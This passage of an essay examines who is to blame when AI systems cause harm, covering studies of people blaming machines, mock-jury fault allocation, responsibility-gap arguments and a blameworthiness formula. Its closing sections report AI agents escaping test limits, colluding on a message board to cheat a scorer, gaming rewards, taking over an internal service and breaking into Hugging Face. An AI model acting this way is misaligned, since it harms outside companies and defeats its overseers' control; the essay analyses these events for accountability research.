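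Altehenger and Menges then consider whether it would be wrong to blame a machine that isn't blameworthy. Blaming an innocent person is unfair mainly because it hurts them, so this objection doesn't apply if blame cannot hurt the machine. They accept that blaming the machine might still let a designer or company escape blame. They reply that in some cases no human is to blame, and in others the culprit is out of reach when the victim needs support, as the robot waiter's maker is unlikely to be in the restaurant. They also claim only that there is a reason to blame machines, which other reasons can outweigh. Experiments are needed to find out how often blaming a machine protects a company.

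### Machines that adapt to blame

Blame could also change how a machine behaves. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways this could work. A system could register complaints and alert a human supervisor, who would decide whether to alter its priorities. Or it could learn from many examples of blame and then use new complaints to correct itself. Dane Gogoshin and Daniel Tigard have argued that reinforcement learning may make the second kind of system possible. Such systems might respond to blame better than people, who sometimes accept criticism but give in to the same temptation again, or attack the critic.

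In the first arrangement, the supervisor does the moral thinking and treats the blame as a fault report. The second depends on what people complain about, and it has the same weakness as other training penalties, because a system can also reduce complaints by hiding its mistakes.

Trystan Goetze objects to blaming machines at all. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) reports Goetze's view that AI systems cannot respond to moral reasons and so cannot be responsible for anything, which means that anyone who blames a machine is "merely shouting into the void". Other people can still hear the shouting, which is all that protest needs, and a machine built to adapt to blame would react to it. But people who reproach a wrongdoer also want the wrongdoer to see what they did and answer for it, and a system that changes its behaviour without grasping the complaint has not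 done this. Goetze's objection therefore doesn't count against protest and signalling, but it is a good reason to doubt that the machine is their real audience.

### Punishment that people don't expect to work

Many people want to punish machines without expecting the punishment to achieve much. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. Before reading about the harm, participants in the machine groups said what they thought punishing such a machine would achieve. On a scale from −2 to 2, they tended to deny that it would provide retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75), although they thought the machine could learn from its wrongful actions (0.55).

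Participants then read the story and rated how much punishment the culprit deserved, from 0 to 3. Machines received an average of 1.42 and humans 2.41. Yet participants thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay compensation, and opposed giving them the physical independence that a criminal sentence could take away.

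People may be less inconsistent than these averages suggest, because part of the conflict may be between different people. Some participants wanted no punishment for machines at all, and those with more faith in deterrence wanted more punishment (r = .34). Still, Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted some punishment whether or not they expected it to work.

People's belief that machines can learn was unrelated to how much they wanted to punish machines (r = −.02). If people punished machines to teach them, those who believed machines could learn should have wanted to punish them more. Similarly, in the experiments on blame between humans, people did not seem to adjust punishment to what a particular wrongdoer could learn. But participants may have been thinking of reprogramming, which a company can do without punishing anything.

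People can also act on an impulse they would not defend. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave people an unfair share of a joint fund. Some gave up part of their own money so that the computer would get less. Afterwards they recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

### Less blame for worse harm

The amount of harm may affect blame differently when the culprit is a robot. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people a story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions the season was dry and many local people fell ill, while in others heavy rain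 diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

Whether Jarvis knew what would happen mattered most. Participants judged the robot's action about as wrong as the employee's, and they were just as willing to say that the robot "knew" what would happen. Stuart and Kneer suspected that participants meant "knew" loosely, so they also offered the more cautious statement that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favour that wording more for the robot than for the human.

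People usually blame humans more when the outcome is worse, and in this study they did so for the employee and the subcontractor when neither had known of the danger. But they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain saved them. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. Their preferred explanation is that people look for a human who is really responsible when the harm is serious, and worry less about this when nobody gets hurt. The story did include another candidate for blame, Shill & Co., whose fields the robot was working in.

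They also consider whether people blame in order to teach. On this explanation, people blame the robot after a lucky escape so that it will be more careful, but after real harm they blame the human whose behaviour caused it. This is hard to believe without a further reason why people would stop teaching the robot, which has as much to learn after making people ill as after a lucky escape.

The evidence for the effect is weak. Only about 43 people read each version, and the drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't (p = .078). The evidence is stronger that outcomes affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the others. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone hoping to build machines that learn from blame. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot could come to prefer situations in which it knowingly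 runs a higher risk of harming people, because people would blame it less when the harm occurred.

### Who chose to rob the bank?

Jarvis worked without instructions, but AI agents usually act for a user who has asked for something. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty participants rated how much blame each deserved, from 0 to 100, and gave the system an average of 78 and the user 45.

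A second study varied who chose the goal and who chose the crime, with just over 50 people reading each version. When the user ordered the hacking, the ratings reversed, to 47 for the system and 87 for the user. When the user asked only for money, the result was close to that of the first study. In the last version, the system decided to seek power and hacked the accounts to pay for it. The ratings barely changed, at 73 for the system and 49 for the user, although this user had chosen neither the goal nor the crime.

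People therefore seem to care about who chose the harmful means. But when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a human carried them out, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even where both had done the same thing. When another version included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their rating for the user, but not for the AI system.

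Earlier work also suggests that people blame a machine more when it seems to act independently. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, cite an experiment by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed a robot without autonomy about as much as the surroundings, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as a human. Other comparisons have found more blame for machines in some cases and more for humans in others, even for car accidents, so a single rule such as "people blame machines less" is unlikely to hold.

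### A jury that cannot blame the machine

American courts do not let a jury find an AI system at fault. Real verdicts therefore contain no record of how many jurors wanted to, or of where their blame went instead. To find out, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors online. Each judged two of four invented cases:

- A fake kidnapping scam used a voice that an AI system had cloned from a woman's TikTok videos.
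- A man with kidney problems followed a diet plan that a friend had got from an AI system, and he ignored the advice to see a doctor.
- An editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it.
- An AI agent deleted files from a shared server, whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The jurors first learned that a person is legally at fault for a harm if they acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and such a harm was foreseeable. They then went through both cases in three phases. In the first, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided all the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned some rules for converting fault into payments and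 divided the fault again, while a calculator displayed what each party would have to pay.

Of the 190 jurors who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. Some of these shares were very small, such as one juror's 2%. Another juror gave the system 65% for deleting the files without checking with anyone, and put no separate blame on the company that deployed it. Jurors blamed the system in about 40% of decisions on the manuscript and 37% on the deleted files, but in only 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the diet. The researchers had written the cases so that the deployer helped cause the first two harms but not the others. This suggests that some jurors may have been blaming the system for what its makers had failed to do. One of them wrote that the system should not repeat confidential text, but that it was up to the deployer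 to teach it that.

Jurors could blame AI systems without believing that the systems have minds. At the end, they rated how far the AI systems they use in daily life can plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. These ratings were at most weakly correlated with how much fault they had assigned to the AI system (0.12 for planning and self-control, 0.11 for feeling). Two thirds of the jurors gave the lowest rating on both questions about feeling. However, Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more. The jurors' ratings may have been a poor guide to how they saw the systems in the cases, since the questions were about everyday systems.

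### Where the machine's share went

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share of the blame shifts to the victim or the user in the second phase. How much blame leaks depends on where that share should have gone. Three jurors who judged the manuscript case each began by assigning 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then had to divide the blame again without assigning any to the AI system.

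| Juror | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage if the deployer should take the whole share | Leakage if everyone's share should grow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | None |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | None |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | About 17 points |

The first measure treats the deployer like an employer who has to answer for an employee. The deployer should take over the system's 15 points, so leakage is the total that the victim and the user gain. The second measure divides each remaining share by 0.85 so that the three add up to 100% again, which means the victim should have 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%. The second juror did almost exactly this. The third went much further and even lowered the deployer's share.

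Jurors gave the AI system some fault in 97 usable decisions. By the first measure, blame leaked in 71 of them, or 73%. The leaked blame went to the user alone in 31 decisions, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. By the second measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 decisions, or 27%. This measure excludes two decisions in which the juror gave the AI system all the fault, because there were no other shares to scale up.

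The range is so wide because many jurors, like the second one, kept the other parties' shares in proportion. Whether this was a leak depends on whether the deployer should have taken the whole share. Nguyen and colleagues present legal arguments that it should have, but do not commit to that view. The proportional measure can also hide a large shift. Suppose a juror first gives 60% to the AI system, 40% to the user and nothing to the deployer, and then gives 100% to the user. The user's share has more than doubled, but the measure counts no leakage because the share grew in proportion.

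The experiment also had no group that divided the fault twice without learning anything new in between, so some jurors may have changed their minds simply because they thought about the case again. Nguyen and colleagues ignored very small changes, but this would not exclude larger changes that came from rethinking the case.

The third phase tested whether jurors would adjust their findings of fault so that a victim would be paid. Under one of the rules, a victim who is even slightly at fault receives nothing. Under another, a defendant who is even slightly at fault may have to pay everything the victim is owed. The other two rules had similar thresholds at about half the fault. Jurors who learned such a rule crossed its threshold in 10 of 258 decisions, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not learned it. Across all the rules, learning one made a result on the victim's side of the threshold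 an estimated 3.9 percentage points more likely, though the effect could have been close to zero.

The few jurors who crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the victim's compensation, and repeated the reasons given for the 50% figure. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had led the editor to think the manuscript would be safe, which the case description did not say.

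Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the law could let victims recover everything they are owed from any careless deployer or user without tempting jurors to invent fault. This would help when blame shifts to a user who has no money, but not in the 23 decisions where it shifted only to the victim. The participants all had university degrees and judged alone from short texts, so a real jury, which deliberates together, might divide the fault differently.

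### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. That person is usually the operator closest to the accident, even if they had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night, with unreliable instruments. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. The pilots made serious mistakes, and public accounts focused on those mistakes. Elish points out that years of automation had given pilots little practice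 at this kind of flying, and that they then had to take over from it at an especially difficult moment.

In the mock trials, the user was often the nearest human, and more of the leaks went to the user alone than to anyone else. But blame also went to victims, who were not operating anything. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, by contrast, people blamed the user less than the AI system unless the user had ordered the crime. Those participants were allowed to blame the machine, whereas a jury is not. The moral crumple zone effect may therefore be strongest when people need a culprit and the rules don't let them blame the machine.

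In the version with the developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause. This suggests that accident investigators could keep the operator's part from looking too large by describing the other people involved, not only the operator's last few minutes at the controls. However, participants were rating causes, and people might not shift their blame in the same way.

Blame could spread to people who had nothing to do with the machine. Companies often give voice assistants a female voice and the work of a secretary or a carer. Stedtler and Leventi fear that users who get used to scolding such an assistant and hearing it apologise will expect women to accept scolding and apologise too. They cite a study in which men interrupted voice assistants more often than women did, and preferred apologies in a female voice. There is some evidence that the way people treat robots carries over to how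 they treat other people, but Stedtler and Leventi don't test their argument that blame carries over too.

### Putting the machine on trial

If people want to punish AI systems, courts could in theory do it. Gabriel Hallevy, a scholar of criminal law, thinks the existing models of criminal liability are enough for this. Ungless and colleagues report his suggestions for adapting human punishments to AI systems, as courts have done for companies. Deletion would replace the death penalty, and an AI system could do community service by working for the public good.

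Criminal sentences for AI systems seem to add little to ordinary repairs. Deleting a dangerous system prevents it from doing more harm, but so does withdrawing it from sale. Retraining may reform it without a conviction. A system sentenced to spend a month sorting hospital appointments gives up no free time, and people do not generally think that switching a machine off hurts it. A court that ordered deletion would also have to decide which copies to delete.

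Peter Asaro raised the basic difficulty with punishing robots in *A Body to Kick, but Still No Soul to Damn* (2011). The title plays on an old complaint that companies have neither a body nor a soul. A robot has a body, but it isn't clear that punishing it would achieve any of the aims people have when they punish one another.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take the case for punishment more seriously. They accept that convicting an AI system could express society's condemnation and discourage people from developing similar products. It would deter developers because they care about losing what they have built, but penalizing them would deter them more directly. Abbott and Sarch ultimately reject punishing AI systems because they think the drawbacks are too great.

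Christina Mulligan gives a different reason for punishing robots. It may satisfy the people they hurt. Victims cannot decide to feel satisfied when a developer is held responsible for what a robot seems to have done. This is the best argument for a trial, because it doesn't require the robot to feel or understand anything. Ungless and colleagues call the possible mismatch between what the law does and what the public wants a "satisfaction gap", but they say researchers know very little about which punishments would close it. Participants in Lima and colleagues' survey did not expect punishing a machine to give them retribution.

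Satisfying the public this way could be expensive for victims. Joanna Bryson and colleagues warn that companies would use a legally responsible machine to avoid liability themselves. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury assigns 15% of the fault to the AI system, as the three jurors first did in the manuscript case. If each party pays only its own share and the system owns nothing, the victim can't recover $15,000 that someone else might have paid. Giving the system its own money would solve this, but most people in the survey opposed the idea.

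Abbott and Sarch would instead require an official "responsible person", who would be liable for crimes the AI system commits. Victims could then blame a human who can understand a reproach and suffer from a penalty. But a company could give the title to a junior employee with no power to stop the system, making that employee a moral crumple zone.

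## Who is to blame when training produces harm that nobody intended?

A company that can't shift the blame to a junior employee may still say that nobody deserves any, because nobody wanted the harm or foresaw it. Suppose the developer of the email agent rewarded it in training for handling requests quickly. The developer never taught the agent to give students' addresses to strangers, and the head of the research group never asked it to. If the agent can't fairly be blamed either, the student seems to have nobody left to blame.

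### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" for such cases in 2004. He was mainly concerned with machines that go on learning while people use them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A learning machine acts on rules it has picked up from experience, which its developer didn't write and its user can't inspect.
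3. Neither of them can therefore predict or control everything it does.
4. So it can do harm for which neither of them is responsible.
5. The machine isn't responsible either, so nobody is.

Most chatbots don't quite fit the second step, because their weights usually stay fixed while people use them. Their developers can so test the finished model before release, which is harder with a machine that keeps changing. But nobody can tell from a model's billions of weights how it will answer a message that no tester thought of. AIhub makes a similar point about AI agents, whose actions result from training data, objectives, design choices and live inputs together.

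Robert Sparrow reached the same conclusion in 2007 by considering the candidates one at a time. He imagined an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. The more the weapon acts on what it has learned, the less its programmers' choices explain what it does. Sparrow compared them to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the weapon into battle but didn't choose its target, so blaming him seems unfair too. Sparrow ruled out the weapon because it can't suffer. He argued that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

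Sparrow's defence of the programmers weakens his defence of the commander. If they warned the army that the weapon attacks the wrong targets, the commander knew this when he sent it out. He can say only that he didn't know when it would happen or who would die.

In October 2026, DT Next's *Product liability* editorial complained that AI companies talk about their programs like parents who regret a teenager's behavior but disclaim responsibility for it. As the manipulation cases suggested, a developer has far more power over a model than parents have over a child.

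In a true responsibility gap, even an investigator who knew every fact would find nobody to blame. Two other problems are easy to confuse with this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone, so the only difficulty is finding them. The sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had several culprits, including a crewman who slept while the doors stood open and designers who had not fitted the right warning lights. The difficulty in that case is deciding how much blame each of them deserves.

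### Do people still direct the system?

Sven Nyholm thinks Matthias and Sparrow make the machine sound too independent. A self-driving car controls its own braking, but people decide where it goes and whether it should be on the road, and its maker can update or withdraw it. Nyholm describes this as a collaboration in which the humans are in charge. On his view, we should therefore look for responsibility among the people who set the machine's goals and supervise it, much as we look to a manager when a team does something wrong.

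Humans are in charge of training, which is a good reason to start any inquiry with them, but being in charge doesn't make someone blameworthy. If a manager gives sensible orders and checks the work, but an employee secretly steals, the employee deserves the blame. Replacing the employee with a machine that can't deserve blame doesn't make the manager guilty.

Peter Königs accepts that there might be responsibility gaps, but he argues that those who worry about them have not made clear when they occur or what would be so bad about them. People already live with harms for which nobody is to blame, such as deaths from lightning. If a self-driving car killed fewer people than human drivers do, it would be odd to reject it because nobody was to blame for some of the deaths. Königs also disputes Sparrow's claim that a war is unjust unless someone can be held responsible for each death.

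Königs is right that having no one to blame is not a disaster in itself. But AI systems, unlike lightning, are built by companies with a financial interest in them. If these companies can escape blame by building systems they don't understand, they have less reason to try to understand them. How serious this problem is depends on whether "we couldn't have known" is a valid excuse for them.

### Answering for harm that was not your fault

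Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may owe the student an explanation. In a 2022 article, Maximilian Kiener argued that people can make themselves answerable by saying so, just as they can give permission by saying so. The head of the research group could tell the student, "I put this agent in charge of my email, so you can come to me about it." Kiener thinks people can do this even after the harm has happened. He rejects an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that a commander could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever a weapon does.

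But the person who volunteers to take responsibility may be the wrong one, or nobody may volunteer. Trystan Goetze, who considers blaming a machine futile, argues that the people who build AI systems are morally entangled with what the systems do. Parents whose small child breaks a neighbour's window should apologise, although they didn't break it. In Goetze's view, developers have a similar duty to take responsibility, whether or not they want to.

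Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there are usually too many answerable people. He says that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own. Kiener holds the driver answerable for the death because everyone who drives has an obligation to avoid hitting people.

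Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you have a reason to take your children to the beach today and don't, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver had reason to keep the child safe and took every reasonable precaution, but he can no longer succeed. The next best thing is to go to the parents, acknowledge his part, and explain the care he took. A driver who shrugged and called it bad luck would disrespect them.

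David Shoemaker disagrees, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement that the driver could defend or ought to revise. The driver's duty to speak is more than ordinary compassion, because a passer-by who saw the accident should be compassionate too, but the parents have no right to demand an account of the passer-by's precautions. Kiener's theory explains this difference better than rival theories do.

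In a self-driving lorry crash, Kiener's conditions could cover the engineers who wrote the software, the testers, the staff who checked it against regulations, the designers of the warning display, and the person in the cab. Each of them may have helped to cause the crash and had some duty to prevent crashes. The parents could therefore question many people. But all of them may be blameless, and any of them can avoid blame by showing that they took proper care. Matthias could accept all of this and still say there is a gap in blame.

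### Predicting the act and predicting its kind

Matthias's argument depends on what a person must be able to predict in order to be blamed. The driver who read a message at the wheel is to blame even though he could have predicted only that he might have an accident, not which wall he would hit. If the first step of the argument requires people to predict the particular act, it is false, since careless drivers can hardly ever do that. The step is plausible if people only have to predict the kind of act, but then the third step is often false. Developers who can't tell what a model will write next may still know what kinds of mistake it makes.

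New York City's chatbot for business owners, MyCity, told employers that they could legally take a share of their workers' tips and that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* Nobody at City Hall wrote these answers, and probably nobody could have predicted the one about the cheese. But by 2024 it was common knowledge that chatbots confidently state made-up facts. As Philosophy News argues, people who know about such weaknesses have a duty to anticipate them, monitor the system and respond.

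The kind of harm must not be defined too broadly, however. Anyone can foresee that an AI system might do something bad, and if this were enough, developers would be to blame for every harm their systems caused. A useful test is whether someone who took the prediction seriously would know what to do about it. For example, a developer who foresees that an agent may give personal details to people who ask politely can restrict its access to the address book, or make it request approval before it sends an address, whereas a developer who foresees only that something may go wrong has no specific precaution to take.

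Foreseeing a kind of harm also isn't enough for blame. Carmakers know that some of their customers will die on the road, and surgeons know that some of their patients won't survive. They are blameworthy only if they took a risk they should not have taken, for example by leaving out an easy precaution. A developer who foresaw the danger and did everything reasonable to prevent it is in the same position as the lorry driver.

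Some harms may still be of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. Matthias's argument works for these, at least until the first harm of that kind happens and other developers can read about it.

### Ignorance that is someone's own fault

A developer may be honestly unaware of a danger because it never looked for one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe a doctor who gives a drug to a patient with a heart condition, and the patient dies. The doctor sincerely believed the drug was safe, but he had been too lazy to read the literature he had received, which warned of this danger.

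Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. The doctor was doing his best with what he knew when he wrote the prescription, so he seems innocent if we look only at that moment. We blame him by tracing the patient's death back to his earlier choice not to read the warnings, when he could have foreseen that this might put a patient at risk. We treat people who cause an accident after choosing to get drunk in the same way.

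Without tracing, a company could escape blame by not testing its email agent for leaks and then truthfully saying it did not know the agent leaked.

Manuel Vargas thinks that philosophers rely on tracing too easily. He imagines Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately made himself into a jerk because jerks seemed to be popular. Years later, Jeff is a manager who lays off his staff cruelly without noticing. People want to blame him, but the teenager could not have foreseen that he would one day lay anybody off. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could foresee he would treat some people badly if he became a jerk. The same distinction between an act and its kind applies to a developer that trains a model to keep going no matter what. The developer can foresee that some tasks will be easier for a model that breaks a rule, even though it can't foresee which rule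 the model will break.

Gideon Rosen raises a more radical objection. The doctor may not have realised that it mattered whether he read the warnings. If so, we must ask whether that ignorance was also his fault, and so on. Rosen thinks that blame requires this chain to end with someone knowingly doing wrong, and that we can seldom be confident that it does. On his view, we should blame people much less often than we do. Most people would answer that the doctor is to blame if he could and should have known better. Rosen's standard would excuse nearly everyone who is merely careless, and most unintended harm from AI systems is likely to involve carelessness if it involves any fault.

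### How much blame?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to calculate how blameworthy someone is for an outcome. They compare what the person did with each thing the person could have done instead:

degree of blameworthiness = reduction in the chance of harm × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*

The reduction is how much less likely the harm would have been if the person had chosen the alternative, or zero if the alternative was no safer. The extra cost is how much more money, time, effort or danger the alternative would have involved for the person, or zero if it would have involved less. *N* sets the scale for costs and must be larger than the highest cost of any option. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest result among them.

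The formula accounts for cost because of cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but he didn't. His choice raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, the largest difference a choice can make, yet people don't usually blame him. If the cost of giving up his life is almost as high as *N*, the second part of the formula brings his blameworthiness close to zero.

Suppose a developer releases an agent that has a 10% chance of causing a serious leak, when a safer version would have had a 2% chance but cost 20 units more. If *N* is 100, the developer's degree of blameworthiness is (0.10 − 0.02) × (100 − 20)/100 = 0.064. A second developer takes the same 10% risk but could have cut it to 5% by changing one setting, at no extra cost. Its degree of blameworthiness is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 for any value of *N*.

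| *N* | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 × 0.98 = 0.078 | 0.05 |

When *N* is small, the expense is a good excuse, and the second developer is about three times as blameworthy as the first. As *N* grows, expense counts for less, and above about 53 the first developer is more blameworthy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that *N* should depend on the situation and that the choice is somewhat subjective. The formula therefore can't settle an argument between a company that thinks a month's delay was too much to ask and a victim who doesn't, but it does show that they disagree about how large *N* should be.

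The result also depends on whose probabilities we use. If the first developer sincerely believed that the risk was 1% and that the safer version would cut it to 0.2%, its degree of blameworthiness falls to 0.0064, a tenth of what it was. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the lazy doctor by the probabilities he should have had after reading the literature, not by his own estimate. This accounts for culpable ignorance, but somebody still has to decide what a developer should have read or tested.

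The formula ignores intention, which has a separate definition. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act not affected it. A surgeon whose patient dies during an operation didn't intend the death, since she didn't operate in order to cause it. She can still be blameworthy for it if a safer operation was available. The formula also ignores luck, because it uses the probabilities from before the act. Two developers who take the same risk get the same figure even if only one of their agents leaks anything.

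### When many people contribute

The calculation gives strange results for groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all catch too much, so that the stocks collapse and nobody can fish the following year. Each expected the others to overfish, in which case his restraint would have made almost no difference. Each therefore has a degree of blameworthiness close to 0. But as a group they could easily have saved the stocks, so the group's degree is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that they don't yet know how to divide the group's blame among its members.

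The problem of many hands is common in companies. Imagine ten engineers who each notice that an email agent sometimes gives out addresses. Each thinks that one complaint won't persuade the managers to delay the release, so none of them complains. If all ten had spoken up, the managers would have listened. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody did anything wrong. One answer is that each engineer had a duty to report the problem, whether or not a report would have worked. Another is that the company is to blame for making reports seem pointless.

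*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a dispute involving both people and software. A lawsuit claims that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an AI tool to refuse care that doctors had approved, and knew the tool was wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made every decision. An engineer could blame the company, the company could blame its case managers, and a case manager could blame the tool.

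In 2026, Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, proposed a systematic way to work through such disputes. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that he divides the human choices behind an AI system into five layers. First, people choose an objective for the system, such as completing tasks. Second, they choose how to train it. Third, they decide who will use it, what it may do, and which safeguards it will have. The fourth layer is the user's instructions, including any attempt to get around the safeguards. The fifth is watching for failures after release and dealing with them.

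At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. He doesn't assume that everyone in the chain is at fault, or that those at fault are equally so. A company that markets a chatbot for health advice can foresee that it may give dangerous advice. If a user works hard to trick a well-protected chatbot, the user may bear most of the responsibility. Hilbert also thinks that a developer can remain responsible for known kinds of failure even if it can't predict each output.

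His fifth layer deserves more attention than it usually gets. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) distinguishes three aspects of responsibility: being the author of an act and liable for it, having a duty of care, and owing others a justification. She finds that the debate about AI has concentrated on the first and, to some extent, the third. Someone can neglect a duty of care for weeks before any harm happens.

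### What OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find a flaw in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its customers. The agents were supposed to work separately on isolated virtual computers without internet access.

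Most of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things. Many of the tasks rewarded neither quality. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. The agents hardly ever gave up. They began leaving notes for one another on an internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

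METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, sent investigators to OpenAI to find out why the agents behaved as they did. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason for attacking was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the answers but believed that the program would reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. The agents took some internal data and copies of four private collections of code from Hugging Face.

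Some agents objected. One wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another recognised that its instructions didn't cover an attack on Hugging Face and stopped, but went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". So the model could give the right moral reason, at least in writing, but a single message could determine whether it acted on that reason. This makes the model a poor candidate for most kinds of blame that philosophers have described. It also gives its developer, OpenAI, something specific to answer for, because the company had trained the model to work with other agents without reliably teaching it which ones to trust.

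### What OpenAI knew

Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted the attack in detail, since it depended on software flaws that nobody had discovered. Whether people there could have predicted an attack of this kind is a different matter. In its technical report, OpenAI describes these events, among others:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
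| Late May | Agents got round the limits on internet access | An internal team saw some of this, and saw an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity brought down the internal service | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down and closed some of the gaps |
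| 7 July | Security tests resumed | Leaders in charge of the response had not grasped the significance of the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July |

By the time the tests resumed, people at OpenAI had seen agents escape their limits, communicate without permission and take over an internal system. An attack on an outside company went beyond this, but what they had seen was specific enough to suggest precautions, such as stopping the tests until somebody had found out what the agents were writing to each other.

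OpenAI seems to have found other signs only afterwards. When its researchers reviewed the training, they saw that the model had increasingly probed the computers it was running on. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time, and received a reward. OpenAI had therefore been unintentionally teaching the model to do such things. The company had studied reward hacking for a decade, so it could foresee that something like this might happen in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

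OpenAI partly accepts the criticism. In its blog post, it says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, published the same day, it says only that they "could have". OpenAI admits a failure only in the blog post, because the signals could have triggered an earlier response even if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew.

Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. A large company gets many security alarms, and the person on call on 27 June didn't know which would matter. But this excuses that person more than it excuses the company, which decided how alarms reached people who could judge them.

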